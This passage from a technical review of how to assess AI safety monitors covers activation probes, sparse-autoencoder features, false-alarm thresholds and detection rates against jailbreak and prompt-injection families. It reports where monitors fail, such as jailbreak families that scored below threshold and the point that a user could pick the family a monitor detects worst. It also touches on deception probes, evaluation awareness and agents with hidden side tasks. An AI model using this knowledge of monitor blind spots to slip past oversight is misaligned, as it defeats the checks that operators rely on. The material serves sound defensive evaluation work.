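Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing equally large sets of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing sets that the researchers picked at random flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's own score by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18% of answers, so the direction does affect the answer, but many of the features most aligned with it have little effect on it. Removing 16 features chosen by a better method, which also considered how strongly each feature fires, flipped nearly 18%.

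The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips didn't come from garbled output. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the model wasn't returning to honest answers either. The experiment shows that these features influence which answer this model gives, at one layer and under one kind of instruction, but not that the model uses them to deceive.

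A similar problem affects the labels that researchers give to SAE features based on the texts that activate them most. Such a label can correctly describe when a feature is active without describing what it does. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) examined a feature in Qwen3-1.7B whose top texts were disclaimers about being an AI. When they amplified it, the voice of a contemplative philosopher replaced the disclaimers.

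### When a correlation is enough

A monitor only needs scores that reliably correlate with the target on the traffic it will receive. The features that changed the probe's score in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment without much affecting the answer could work well for this purpose. A probe that responds partly to suspicious words might also be a useful first filter, as long as harmful requests keep using those words. Knowing what the probe responds to still helps, because it suggests which changes in traffic will make the probe fail.

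A safety case usually needs more, because it often makes a claim about why the model behaves as it does. When Anthropic inhibited Claude Mythos Preview's evaluation-awareness vectors, it also had to assume that this removed the awareness, and that assumption needs its own evidence. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, removing a direction with an AUROC of 0.98 left 82% of answers unchanged. A behaviour that persists after such an intervention may still depend on the concept through another part of the activations. Before citing an unchanged result, researchers should show that the same intervention changes behaviour in a case where they know the concept matters.

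### A strict test where the labels are certain

Programming languages avoid the labelling problem, since grammar determines whether the word "for" begins a loop. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, used this to measure how individual neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a small code model, respond to Python constructs. For each construct, a program generates one set of prompts that contain it (set A) and another with the same word in a different role, such as "for" inside a comment (set B). It draws variable names, nesting and nearby code at the rates found in public Python files. A third set of ordinary code gives each neuron's usual mean $\mu_0$ and spread $\sigma_0$ at that kind of position. The neuron's entry in the profile is then

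$$\operatorname{mean}_A(z) - \operatorname{mean}_B(z), \qquad z = \frac{x - \mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

where $x$ is its activation. An entry of 2 means that the neuron responds to the loop, beyond its response to the word, by twice its usual spread.

Wilam drew two sets of prompts and treated the disagreement between the two profiles as noise. Before interpreting a profile, he also checked that the method found almost nothing when he shuffled the labels of A and B or compared two halves of the same set. The real profiles were at least six times as large as the 95th percentile of these null results. He then set the 5% of neurons with the largest entries to zero. For 14 of the 16 constructs he could test, this harmed the model's predictions at the end of pretraining more than zeroing random neurons did. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect on almost every construct, so their accuracy could not distinguish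 strongly represented constructs from weakly represented ones.

Even here, for eight compound statements, including loops, the surrounding code differed between sets A and B by more than the design allowed. Building matched sets for deception would be much harder, because no grammar defines which prompts belong in set A.

### A procedure for assessors

An assessor can test concept validity in five steps, of which the last is essential only for causal claims.

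1. Run control tasks. Train the same kind of probe on shuffled labels and test it on new data. If it beats chance, information is leaking between the training and test sets. Then train it to predict things that should not matter, such as which dataset an example came from. If these predict the label perfectly, as in Sahoo and colleagues' data, the assessor needs different data.

2. Add matched negatives, which share the target's topic and format but lack the concept. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe to tell benchmark questions from ordinary chat, then rewrote ordinary requests as benchmark questions. The probe classed 94.5% of them as tests. After training on both formats for both classes, it made this mistake on 7.2%. All the ordinary requests still came from one dataset, however, so the new probe may have learned to recognise that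 dataset. A final check should use sources absent from training.

3. Test counterfactual pairs, which differ in one respect. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, turned harmful requests into harmless ones with the same structure, for example by replacing "bomb" with "bread" in a request for instructions. Probes for harmful requests still flagged most of them, and up to 92% in one dataset. Accuracy largely recovered when the researchers paraphrased the harmless versions. For deception, the better pair keeps the statement the same and changes what the model believes, as with the two models that denied the same goal.

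4. Compare the probe with a text-only baseline. Wang and colleagues found that a classifier that simply counts words and short phrases usually exceeded 95% accuracy on the same data, close to the probes' 98% or more. A harder test can favour the probe. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests of agents with hidden side tasks, the best probe on one large model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more harmful steps than a language model reading the transcript, at a false positive rate of 1%. But that language model saw neither the agent's system prompt nor its reasoning, so it had less to go on. Another option is to measure how much a text monitor improves when it also receives the probe's scores.

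5. Intervene on the representation, as the benchmark suites MIB and AxBench also do, and compare the effect with random changes of the same size. Sahoo and colleagues found no significant difference between the two (p = 0.286). The assessor should also check that the output stays coherent. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that common checks for loops and length reported no degeneration even where the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. The change in behaviour should also be specific to the concept, and not just a general shift towards one answer.

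If the probe fails on matched negatives or counterfactual pairs, its developer needs better training data or a narrower target. If it does no better than the text-only baseline, the operator may as well use the baseline, unless the probe takes less compute or makes different mistakes. A probe that fails only the intervention test can still run as a monitor, but a safety case shouldn't cite it to explain the model's behaviour.

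## Setting an alarm threshold and checking that it holds

Even a probe that tracks the right concept needs a threshold before it can raise alarms. Threshold calibration means choosing one that keeps false alarms within the budget. Researchers also use "calibration" to mean probability calibration, a separate property in which scores match how often the event occurs. For example, about 80% of the requests scoring 0.8 would be harmful.

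A monitor can stay within its allowed false-positive rate even if its scores are not accurate probabilities. If a developer squares every score and the threshold, the same requests raise alarms, so the false-positive rate stays the same. But a request that scored 0.8 now scores 0.64, and those can't both be the right probability. A monitor with perfect probabilities can also exceed the allowed rate, and will do so if the operator sets the threshold too low.

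### Which decisions need which

A simple alarm needs only threshold calibration. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) describes a way to set a threshold for any classifier whose higher scores indicate a likelier target, even if the scores aren't probabilities.

Probability calibration matters when the operator uses the score as a probability. An operator who considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm should block any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful, which only works if a score of 0.01 means a 1% chance. A system that sends only uncertain cases to a second check also needs calibrated scores, because a confident mistake never reaches that check. So does an assessor who combines the score with other evidence.

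Probabilities, like precision, depend on how common harmful requests are. Suppose a monitor is well calibrated on a test set in which half the requests are harmful, and it gives prompt A a score of 0.88, or odds of about 7 to 1 that the prompt is harmful. In a service where ten requests in a million are harmful, the same score corresponds to odds of about 7 to 100,000, or a probability of about 0.007%. The false-positive rate is measured only on harmless requests, so it doesn't change when harmful ones are rarer.

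### Measuring probability calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). An assessor sorts $N$ cases into bins by score, commonly ten bins of equal width, and calculates

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b\right|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of cases in bin $b$, $\text{conf}_b$ is their average score and $\text{acc}_b$ is the share that are targets. By convention, an ECE below 0.05 counts as good.

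Suppose a monitor scores 1,000 requests, 16 of which are attacks. It gives 990 requests a score of 0.01 and the other ten a score of 0.90, and each group contains eight attacks. The gap between the score and the actual attack rate is about 0.002 in the low-scoring group and 0.1 in the high-scoring group. Averaging these gaps, weighted by the number of requests, gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.003, which looks excellent even though half the attacks scored 0.01.

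*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) reports this pattern in real detectors of prompt injection, which read text rather than activations, though the arithmetic is the same. In one test, Prompt-Guard-2, a small classifier from Meta, scored 60 emails and tables containing planted scams or misinformation, along with 778 harmless documents. Its ECE over all the documents was 0.062, close to the conventional limit. On the attacks alone it was 0.907, so the average attack scored only about 0.09. A detector that scored every document 0 would have had an overall ECE of 0.072, only slightly worse.

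The pooled expected calibration error (ECE) hides missed attacks because harmless cases outnumber attacks. Biswas proves that $m$ confidently missed attacks among $N$ cases can add at most $m/N$ to the pooled ECE, so the rarer attacks are, the less the ECE reflects them.

However, the attack-only figure is better read as a measure of how low attacks score than as a strict measure of probability calibration. Any monitor that sometimes confuses attacks with harmless requests will have an attack-only error above zero, however good its probabilities. In the example of 1,000 requests, the error would be 0.545 even though the scores are nearly right as probabilities. Prompt-Guard-2 still caught 78% of the 60 attacks because its threshold was only 0.004. But it also flagged 14.5% of the harmless documents, although Biswas had set that threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on another dataset.

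Low scores on attacks are a serious problem for a system that sends only uncertain cases to a second check. The attacks that Biswas's detectors missed had average scores of roughly 0.001 to 0.007. A rule that escalates only scores near 0.5 would pass attacks with scores this low as safe.

Activation probes vary widely in calibration. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on four open-weight models to judge whether medical answers were correct, and tested them on four writing styles, from textbook prose to clinical shorthand. The expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.341 over the 16 combinations of model and style. Platt scaling, which uses separate data to fit a curve from raw scores to observed outcomes, reduced it to 0.135. The remaining error may be partly noise,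 since each final test had only about 100 answers. With 100 answers spread evenly over ten bins, even perfectly calibrated probabilities would have an ECE of about 0.1 by chance.

Other probes were much better calibrated. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.010 or less on four kinds of text, and *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes nonlinear probes for harmful content as reasonably well calibrated. Operators who need probabilities therefore have to measure the calibration of the probe they use, on data with a realistic share of targets.

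### Choosing the threshold

To set a threshold, an operator collects scores from $m$ harmless cases that were not used in training. Choosing the score that 5% of these cases exceed does not reliably meet a 5% false-positive budget, because the cases are a random sample and the threshold is about as likely to be too low as too high. When Tong and colleagues tried this method on 1,000 simulated datasets, only about half of the thresholds kept the true false-positive rate within 5%.

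Gao follows a stricter rule, which sets the threshold at the $r$th highest of the $m$ harmless scores and raises an alarm only for scores above it. If the scores have no ties, the true false-positive rate at that threshold follows a $\text{Beta}(r, m-r+1)$ distribution. The operator can use this distribution to calculate an upper limit on the rate with 95% confidence for each $r$, then choose the largest $r$ whose limit is within the budget.

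The strictest threshold this rule can give is the highest of the $m$ scores, so that case determines the minimum amount of data. Let $\alpha$ be the budget and $\delta$ the accepted risk of exceeding it, and let $c$ be the score that a harmless case exceeds with probability $\alpha$. The threshold breaks the budget only if it falls below $c$, which requires all $m$ scores to fall below $c$. Each does so with probability $1-\alpha$, so if the cases are independent, the risk is $(1-\alpha)^m$. Keeping this risk within $\delta$ requires

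$$(1-\alpha)^m \le \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

The inequality changes direction because $\log(1-\alpha)$ is negative. Nuclear engineers have used the same result, known as Wilks' formula, since the early 1990s, as Blatman, Delage and colleagues (2017) explain in *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination*.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* distinguishes a threshold that meets the budget with high probability from one that meets it on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. The average guarantee is weaker but needs less data. An operator who relies on it with only the minimum number of cases has a more than one-in-three chance of exceeding the budget.

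| False-alarm budget | Minimum cases, 95% confidence | Minimum cases, on average | Risk of exceeding the budget with the smaller number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9 | 39% |
| 5% | 59 | 19 | 38% |
| 1% | 299 | 99 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 | 37% |

An operator with live traffic can easily collect 3,000 harmless requests, but few agent benchmarks contain 3,000 independent tasks. Meeting these minimums allows the operator to set a threshold, but doesn't ensure that the monitor catches anything at that threshold.

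More data allows a less strict threshold. With a 5% false-positive budget, the number of calibration cases that may score above the threshold is zero out of 59, one out of 100, or 11 out of 372. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) notes that the rule is often stricter than necessary with small samples, because the threshold must equal one of the observed scores. With 69 cases and a 5% budget, the average false-positive rate would be only 1.4%, and the monitor would miss targets that a less strict threshold would catch.

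Tied scores can make the problem worse. *PrefixGuard* (2026) tested monitors that read the text records of AI agents and sort them into a limited number of risk levels. At a 10% false-alarm budget, 25 of 48 runs raised no alarms, because so many successful tasks had reached the highest risk level that any threshold within the budget had to exclude it. An earlier version of the test appeared to catch more failures, but only because a rounding error let scores equal to the threshold raise alarms.

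### Why repeated rows do not count

The formula applies to independent cases, and benchmark data often contain fewer independent cases than rows. Suppose an operator has 60 harmless rows, made up of ten attempts at each of six tasks. If all ten attempts at a task get the same score, the highest of the 60 scores is the highest of only six independent scores. The risk of exceeding a 5% budget is then $0.95^6$, or 74%, but an operator who treats all 60 rows as independent will calculate it as $0.95^{60}$, or 5%.

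Most real data fall between these extremes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that a group of perfectly correlated results counts as a single observation. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, accounting for the correlation between questions on the same passage tripled the standard error, which is equivalent to having about a ninth as many questions. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, therefore resamples whole groups when it estimates uncertainty.

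Gao deals with this by calibrating on one score per AgentDojo case, the highest among its harmless attempts. This also matches the alarm, which applies to the whole case.

### Gao's audit of four monitors

Gao applied these rules to four tasks. The first is to recognise high-stakes requests in data from McKenzie and colleagues' study. The second is to predict whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, before the model writes anything. The third, the AgentDojo task, is to predict whether an agent will carry out a planted instruction. The fourth is to predict whether an agent using SuiteCRM, a web program for managing customer records, will fail at its task.

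For each task, Gao compared a monitor based on text, one based on activations and one that combined them. The text monitors also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model, except on the high-stakes task. Gao set the thresholds at 95% confidence on separate harmless cases, and required a monitor to catch at least 80% of targets at both a 5% and a 10% budget. Gao fixed the whole procedure before generating the test data for the two agent tasks, but had already seen results on the benchmarks used for the other two.

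The table gives the false-positive and true-positive rates on the test data.

| Task (harmless calibration cases) | Monitor | AUROC | FPR / TPR, 5% budget | FPR / TPR, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests (69) | Text | 0.940 | 0.3% / 38% | 5.0% / 67% |
| | Activations | 0.945 | 1.0% / 50% | 2.0% / 65% |
| | Both | 0.957 | 0.7% / 64% | 2.3% / 74% |
| Refusals (372) | Text | 0.899 | 4.7% / 61% | 11.8% / 74% |
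| | Activations | 0.934 | 1.8% / 72% | 8.7% / 78% |
| | Both | 0.935 | 2.4% / 72% | 9.1% / 78% |
| AgentDojo (100) | Text | 0.786 | 2.7% / 5% | 20.0% / 58% |
| | Activations | 0.803 | 0% / 5% | 18.7% / 53% |
| | Both | 0.799 | 0% / 3% | 20.0% / 58% |
| Web agent (23) | Text | 0.850 | No threshold | No threshold |
| | Activations | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |
| | Both | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

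Adding activations to the text monitor raised detection at the 5% budget on the first two tasks, from 38% to 64% for high-stakes requests and from 61% to 72% for refusals. The gain for refusals remained when Gao removed test requests that also appeared in the training data. But no monitor reached 80% detection at either budget, for reasons that differed between tasks.

**Too little data to set a threshold.** The web-agent task had 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% budget and the 59 needed for a 5% budget. Gao therefore set no threshold, and the monitors raised no alarms. A developer could truthfully report a false-positive rate of zero for such a monitor, even though it would also miss every harmful case. The shortfall matters much more for the smaller budget. If Gao had used the highest of the 23 scores as the threshold, there would have been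 a 9% risk of exceeding the 10% budget and a 31% risk of exceeding the 5% budget. Fixing the shortfall would require more independent tasks rather than more steps from the same tasks.

**Poor separation in the tail.** A monitor with a respectable AUROC may have too few targets above the threshold that a low budget requires, as in the earlier table of ten cases. The refusal monitor had plenty of calibration data. When Gao dropped the safety margin and used the plain 5% cut-off, the activation monitor's detection rose only from 72% to 75%, so more calibration data would not have raised detection to 80%. The developer would need a better probe.

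The high-stakes result is harder to interpret because some of the shortfall may come from scarce data. With 69 calibration cases, the combined monitor's false-positive rate was only 0.7% at the 5% budget and 2.3% at the 10% budget. It might catch considerably more targets if the operator had enough data to use the whole budget.

On AgentDojo, the activation monitor caught two of 38 target cases at the 5% budget. Another version, which averaged activations over the whole request, caught none despite an AUROC of 0.92. Gao measured AUROC over single attempts and detection over whole cases, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but a developer choosing by AUROC would have picked the version that caught nothing. The 38 target cases were also two fewer than Gao had required in advance, which leaves these rates imprecise.

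With a false-alarm budget of 10%, the AgentDojo activation monitor's threshold did not hold on the test cases. The calculated upper limit on its false-alarm rate was 8.9%, but it raised false alarms on 14 of 75 test cases (18.7%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%, so Gao concludes that the two sets differed. The text monitor also exceeded the budget, with false alarms on 15 of 75 cases, which suggests that the cause is the cases rather than anything particular to activations.

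Gao's calculation also assumes that the 100 calibration cases were independent. AgentDojo creates cases by pairing ordinary tasks with planted instructions, so several cases can share a task. If many did, the effective number of cases was smaller than 100, which could explain some of the excess. Either way, a threshold failed on new tasks from the same benchmark, with the same agent and the same kind of attack. Deployment will usually involve larger changes, such as a move from curated prompts to real users' prompts, or an update to the monitored model.

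### When a lower AUROC is better

Gao also retrained the refusal monitor with an objective that covers only false-positive rates up to 10%. The new monitor ranked pairs less well overall, with AUROC falling from 0.934 to 0.918. But it did better within the operator's 10% false-positive limit, where detection rose from 78% to 81% and the false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%.

Gao ran this exploratory experiment after seeing the test results, and a similar attempt for the 5% budget reduced detection from 72% to 57%, so it doesn't establish a better way to train monitors. But one example is enough to show that the monitor with the highest AUROC can be the worse alarm.

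### Telling the failures apart

When a tool performs poorly in a new setting, an assessor can check whether the threshold is at fault by resetting it on harmless cases from that setting. If detection and false alarms both return to acceptable levels, the old threshold was in the wrong place. If detection stays poor, the tool's scores don't separate harmful from harmless cases well enough for any threshold to work.

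Biswas did this for ProtectAI-v2, another text detector. With a threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the detector flagged 40% of harmless emails and tables. Resetting the threshold for those documents brought false alarms back to 1%, but the detector then missed at least 98% of the attacks planted in them. Biswas also used a language model as a judge, and its threshold was too high. The judge had an AUROC of 0.91 on instructions that hijack a model's task, but it missed 80% of them. It flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents, a tenth of the allowed rate, so a lower threshold would probably have caught more attacks.

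The best threshold can also change a lot when only the writing style changes. For one model Mishra and colleagues studied, the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error ranged from 0.04 for one style to 1.00 for another.

A clean result on a small test set doesn't prove that a threshold holds. The AgentDojo activation monitor raised no false alarms on 75 cases at the 5% budget, but the 95% confidence interval for its true false-positive rate extends to 4.8%. Live traffic gives a much larger sample, and the operator doesn't have to label it to check the budget. When ten requests in a million are harmful, the share of all requests that raise an alarm is within 0.001 percentage points of the false-positive rate. If the budget is 1% and alarms go off on 3% of requests, the threshold has failed. Counting alarms doesn't measure the true-positive rate, because a missed harmful request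 raises no alarm.

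## Measuring what the tool misses

Finding out what a monitor misses requires testing it on cases already known to be targets. There are three kinds of gap to look for, and each needs its own test. First, a monitor for harmful requests may catch most of them but miss those that use one kind of jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model answer something it would normally refuse. Second, a representation of deception may cover outright lies but not misleading omissions, which are also deceptive. Third, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns a dictionary of features without labels, may have no feature for some of the model's concepts.

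### Detection by kind of attack

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tests four detectors that read a model's internals, each on four open-weight chat models: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmful. GradSafe uses gradients, which show how training on the prompt would change the model's weights. HiddenDetect looks for internal signs of refusal, and the fourth detector is a linear probe. The attacks came from twelve published families of jailbreak and were non-adaptive, meaning that nobody rewrote the prompts to get past the detectors.

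The researchers set thresholds for a 5% false-positive limit using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a dataset of real user prompts, MTK's false-positive rate was 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model. GradSafe and the probe also exceeded the limit on all four models, and HiddenDetect did on three. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could explain rates up to about 9%, but most were higher. MTK raised fewer false alarms when the researchers calibrated it on equally small samples of ToxicChat, so the kind of calibration prompt mattered more than the number.

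Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought false alarms back to about 5% but lowered detection. The probe's average true-positive rate on Vicuna fell from 77% to 40%. The table gives each detector's range over the four models. The last three columns are averages over the twelve families, with thresholds set on real users' prompts.

| Detector | FPR on ToxicChat with a 5% threshold from Dolly | AUROC | TPR, 5% budget | TPR, 1% budget |
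|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 12–27% | 0.91–0.96 | 55–74% | 13–37% |
| GradSafe | 8–30% | 0.79–0.95 | 35–70% | 18–22% |
| HiddenDetect | 3–10% | 0.59–0.93 | 9–53% | 1–27% |
| Linear probe | 12–20% | 0.88–0.95 | 40–71% | 19–42% |

The best average at a 1% budget was 41.6%, for the probe on Llama-3. The share of prompts caught also varied widely between families. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for the SAA family but caught only one of 500 prompts at the 5% budget. On Llama-2, it caught 11% of SAA prompts and 3% of Zulu prompts, again with AUROCs above 0.9. On Mistral, it caught every SAA prompt but only 11% of AutoDAN prompts and 12% of DrAttack prompts.

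AUROC and detection can diverge this far when a family's scores bunch together just below the threshold. Suppose every attack in a family scores higher than 92% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 8%. The AUROC is 0.92, but if the threshold is set so that only 5% of harmless prompts exceed it, every attack falls below it and the monitor catches none. Allowing 9% false positives would catch them all. MTK's results for SAA on Llama-2 were close to this pattern. Detection rose from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. In other cases the ranking was poor. HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.09 for SAA on Llama-3, which no change of threshold would fix.

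In 11 of the 16 pairings of detector and model, at least one family with 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of 0.85 or higher but a detection rate below 20% at the 5% budget. The original SAA prompts all make the same request, so the researchers also built a set with 850 different requests. MTK still caught only 11% of them on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 2% on Vicuna.

A much simpler check, which measures perplexity (how improbable the text is under a language model), did better on this family. At a 1% budget, it caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, while no internal detector caught more than 10% on any model. Across all twelve families, however, it caught an average of only 9% to 17%. An operator who knows a monitor's gaps may thus be able to fill some of them with a check that is too weak to use alone.

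### When fixing one gap opens another

Evaluators could easily overlook the choice of reference prompts in MTK. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 harmful reference prompts with SAA-style examples, none of which were in the test set. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. They reset the threshold each time and averaged over three sets of reference prompts.

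| Model | SAA detected: control → SAA examples | Other eleven families: control → SAA examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0% → 71% | 56% → 56% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% → 100% | 79% → 73% |
| Mistral | 36% → 32% | 42% → 10% |
| Vicuna | 1% → 100% | 56% → 49% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the new examples closed the SAA gap but lowered detection of the other families. On Mistral, they lowered detection of both SAA and the other families. These results are less surprising because MTK flags prompts whose relation to the reference set is unusual for a harmless prompt, which isn't the same as measuring harmfulness. On three of the models, SAA prompts had fewer harmful references near them than harmless prompts did. A developer who patches a monitor after finding a gap should therefore retest every family, not only the one that prompted the change.

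Even random changes to the reference set can change detection rates. When the researchers redrew it and kept the test prompts fixed, detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. A good result on one reference set may be luck, so developers should report the range over several.

These figures measure detection of attack prompts, some of which would have done no harm. A manual check of 40 answers that an automatic judge had marked as harmful found that only three gave help someone could act on. The tests also used adapted versions of GradSafe on three of the models and of HiddenDetect on all four, so the results are a poor basis for ranking the detectors. They still show that a detector's average performance does not reliably predict its performance on any one attack family. Since the attacks are public, a user could pick the family that a monitor detects worst.

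### The full range of a concept

A tool can also miss cases because its representation covers only part of a concept. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with six everyday concepts with many members: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. A representation is complete if it captures everything relevant to the concept, and exclusive if it captures nothing else. For example, a representation of animals that produced only mammals would be exclusive but incomplete, while one that also produced tractors would not be exclusive.

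The test works by drawing random points from the representation and seeing what the model writes when it receives them. Many of the representations are subspaces with a centre $b$ and a set of directions, the columns of a matrix $L$. The researchers draw random coefficients $z$, compute a point $p$, and mix it into the model's activation $h$ while the model answers an unrelated prompt:

$$p = Lz + b, \qquad h' = (1-\alpha)h + \alpha p$$

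The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. They draw 30 points for each of five test prompts. A language model then judges from 0 to 2 whether each answer clearly expresses the concept, which measures exclusivity. For completeness, it lists the animals mentioned in all the answers and their categories, and the researchers calculate how evenly these are spread. The measure is entropy, which is zero if every answer mentions the same thing. In its simplest normalised form, the entropy over $K$ categories with shares $q_i$ is

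$$\frac{-\sum_i q_i \log q_i}{\log K}$$

With six categories of animal, answers split evenly between mammals and birds would score 0.39, and answers spread evenly over all six would score 1. The researchers add the score for individual animals to the score for categories to get a diversity score out of 2. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the scores for concept, diversity, fluency and following the prompt, so one very low score pulls it down.

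On Gemma-3-1B, the smallest model tested, the five methods that fitted a subspace around the concept's average activation scored 1.54 to 1.59 overall. Two methods that used a single direction scored 1.04 and 0.68, and a set of SAE features scored 0.99. The better single-direction method gave answers almost as diverse as those from the subspaces (1.42 against about 1.5), but scored lower overall mainly because its answers were often unrelated to the concept. The centre of the subspace mattered a lot. Random points around the concept's average, with no learned directions, scored 1.39 on this model, though they did much worse on the other three.

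The researchers also withheld some members of each concept, or whole categories, when fitting the representations. One subspace method still produced about 72 instances of animals missing from its training data, compared with six for the weaker single direction. For days of the week, a curve fitted through all seven days scored 1.93 on Gemma-3-27B, and a curve fitted with some days missing scored 1.84. But no method consistently beat asking the model to mention the concept.

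This is a promising way to test a representation, but it is not evidence about any oversight monitor. Producing varied animals is a different task from recognising them, and none of the six concepts concerns safety. The completeness score also depends on a list of categories, which is easy to write for animals, but a comparable test for deception would need an agreed list that included lies, omissions, exaggerations and false denials. The judge is also a language model, and the experiments covered only one layer of each model.

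Feature absorption, in which specific features take over part of a general one, can cause SAE features used as detectors to miss cases. In an example from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), a feature for words beginning with S fires on only seven of ten such words, missing "short", "small" and "sound". People who label a feature from the texts that activate it most would not notice these misses, since those texts all begin with S. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet first published in 2024, researchers could check whether texts that activated a feature matched its label, but found it harder to measure how reliably matching texts activated the feature. An assessor needs the second measurement to know what a detector misses.

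### What a dictionary of features leaves out

Anything in the difference between an activation $x$ and its SAE reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is invisible to someone who looks only at the features. The usual measure of this loss is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which compares the error with that of always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

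The share of variance that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) explains can be very misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models studied lies along a single direction. This variance comes from a few extremely large activations that help the model manage attention and often depend little on the text. Suppose one direction holds 99.9% of the variance, and an SAE reconstructs it perfectly but loses a third of everything else. The SAE still explains about 99.97% of the variance, because it has lost only a third of the remaining 0.1%. The paper's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B were very close to this example, explaining 99.96% of all variance but leaving 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

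In general, if a share $w_1$ of the variance lies along that direction and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the loss outside it is

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w_1}$$

Across the models tested, the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had a loss of 12% to 33% outside the dominant direction. These SAEs were fairly small, so larger ones may do better, but the problem also affects Gemma Scope 2, Google's public collection of SAEs, where the loss outside that direction was about 2.1 times the figure for all directions combined. Training an SAE with the dominant direction removed cut the remaining loss by a third on Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% on the other models tested.

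Another way to measure the loss is to replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ and see how much worse the model predicts text. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 result in which GPT-4, running on reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features, predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports scores that look far better, with SAEs recovering 98% or more of Gemma-2-2B's performance. But such scores usually set 0% at the model's performance with the activations deleted. Deleting them ruins the model, so the last 1% or 2% may still be a considerable loss. The two kinds of measurement can also disagree. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that letting more features be active at once hardly changed the variance explained but improved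 the model's predictions.

Good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. In 200 runs, reconstruction was nearly perfect, yet no SAE recovered the full set. The learned feature closest to a true one typically had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7, below the 0.95 that counted as a match. The data deliberately contained features that occur together, which are hard to separate, so real activations may be easier. But results also vary between runs on real models. When Delisle and Tan trained another SAE on the same data from a different random start, only 44% to 68% of features had a close match, even after they had removed the dominant direction.

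The most direct test is to search a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for features that represent concepts the model certainly knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* found features for only about 60% of them in its largest SAE, which had 34 million features. Whether a concept had a feature depended largely on how often the concept appeared in the training data. An SAE with $N$ working features had about a 50% chance of including a concept that appears roughly once in $N$ tokens. The largest SAE had only about 12 million working features, since the rest never activated. It would need about 80 times as many to have the same chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

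The features an SAE learns depend on its training data as well as its size. Sharkey and colleagues describe SAEs trained on general text that had no good features for refusing harmful requests, whereas SAEs trained on chat data had them. Measuring coverage by finding the best match to each known concept also requires a baseline. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), which used images, matching scores rose with dictionary size even for untrained SAEs, because there were more features to choose from.

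### Could a developer list every dangerous feature?

Some researchers hope that a developer could argue a model is safe by compiling a complete dictionary of its features, inspecting each one, and finding none dangerous. This idea, called enumerative safety, is attractive because it might cover situations that no test had tried. Shah and colleagues write that it requires people to interpret each feature correctly and the method to find every feature. They consider it "extremely ambitious and likely unachievable with current techniques".

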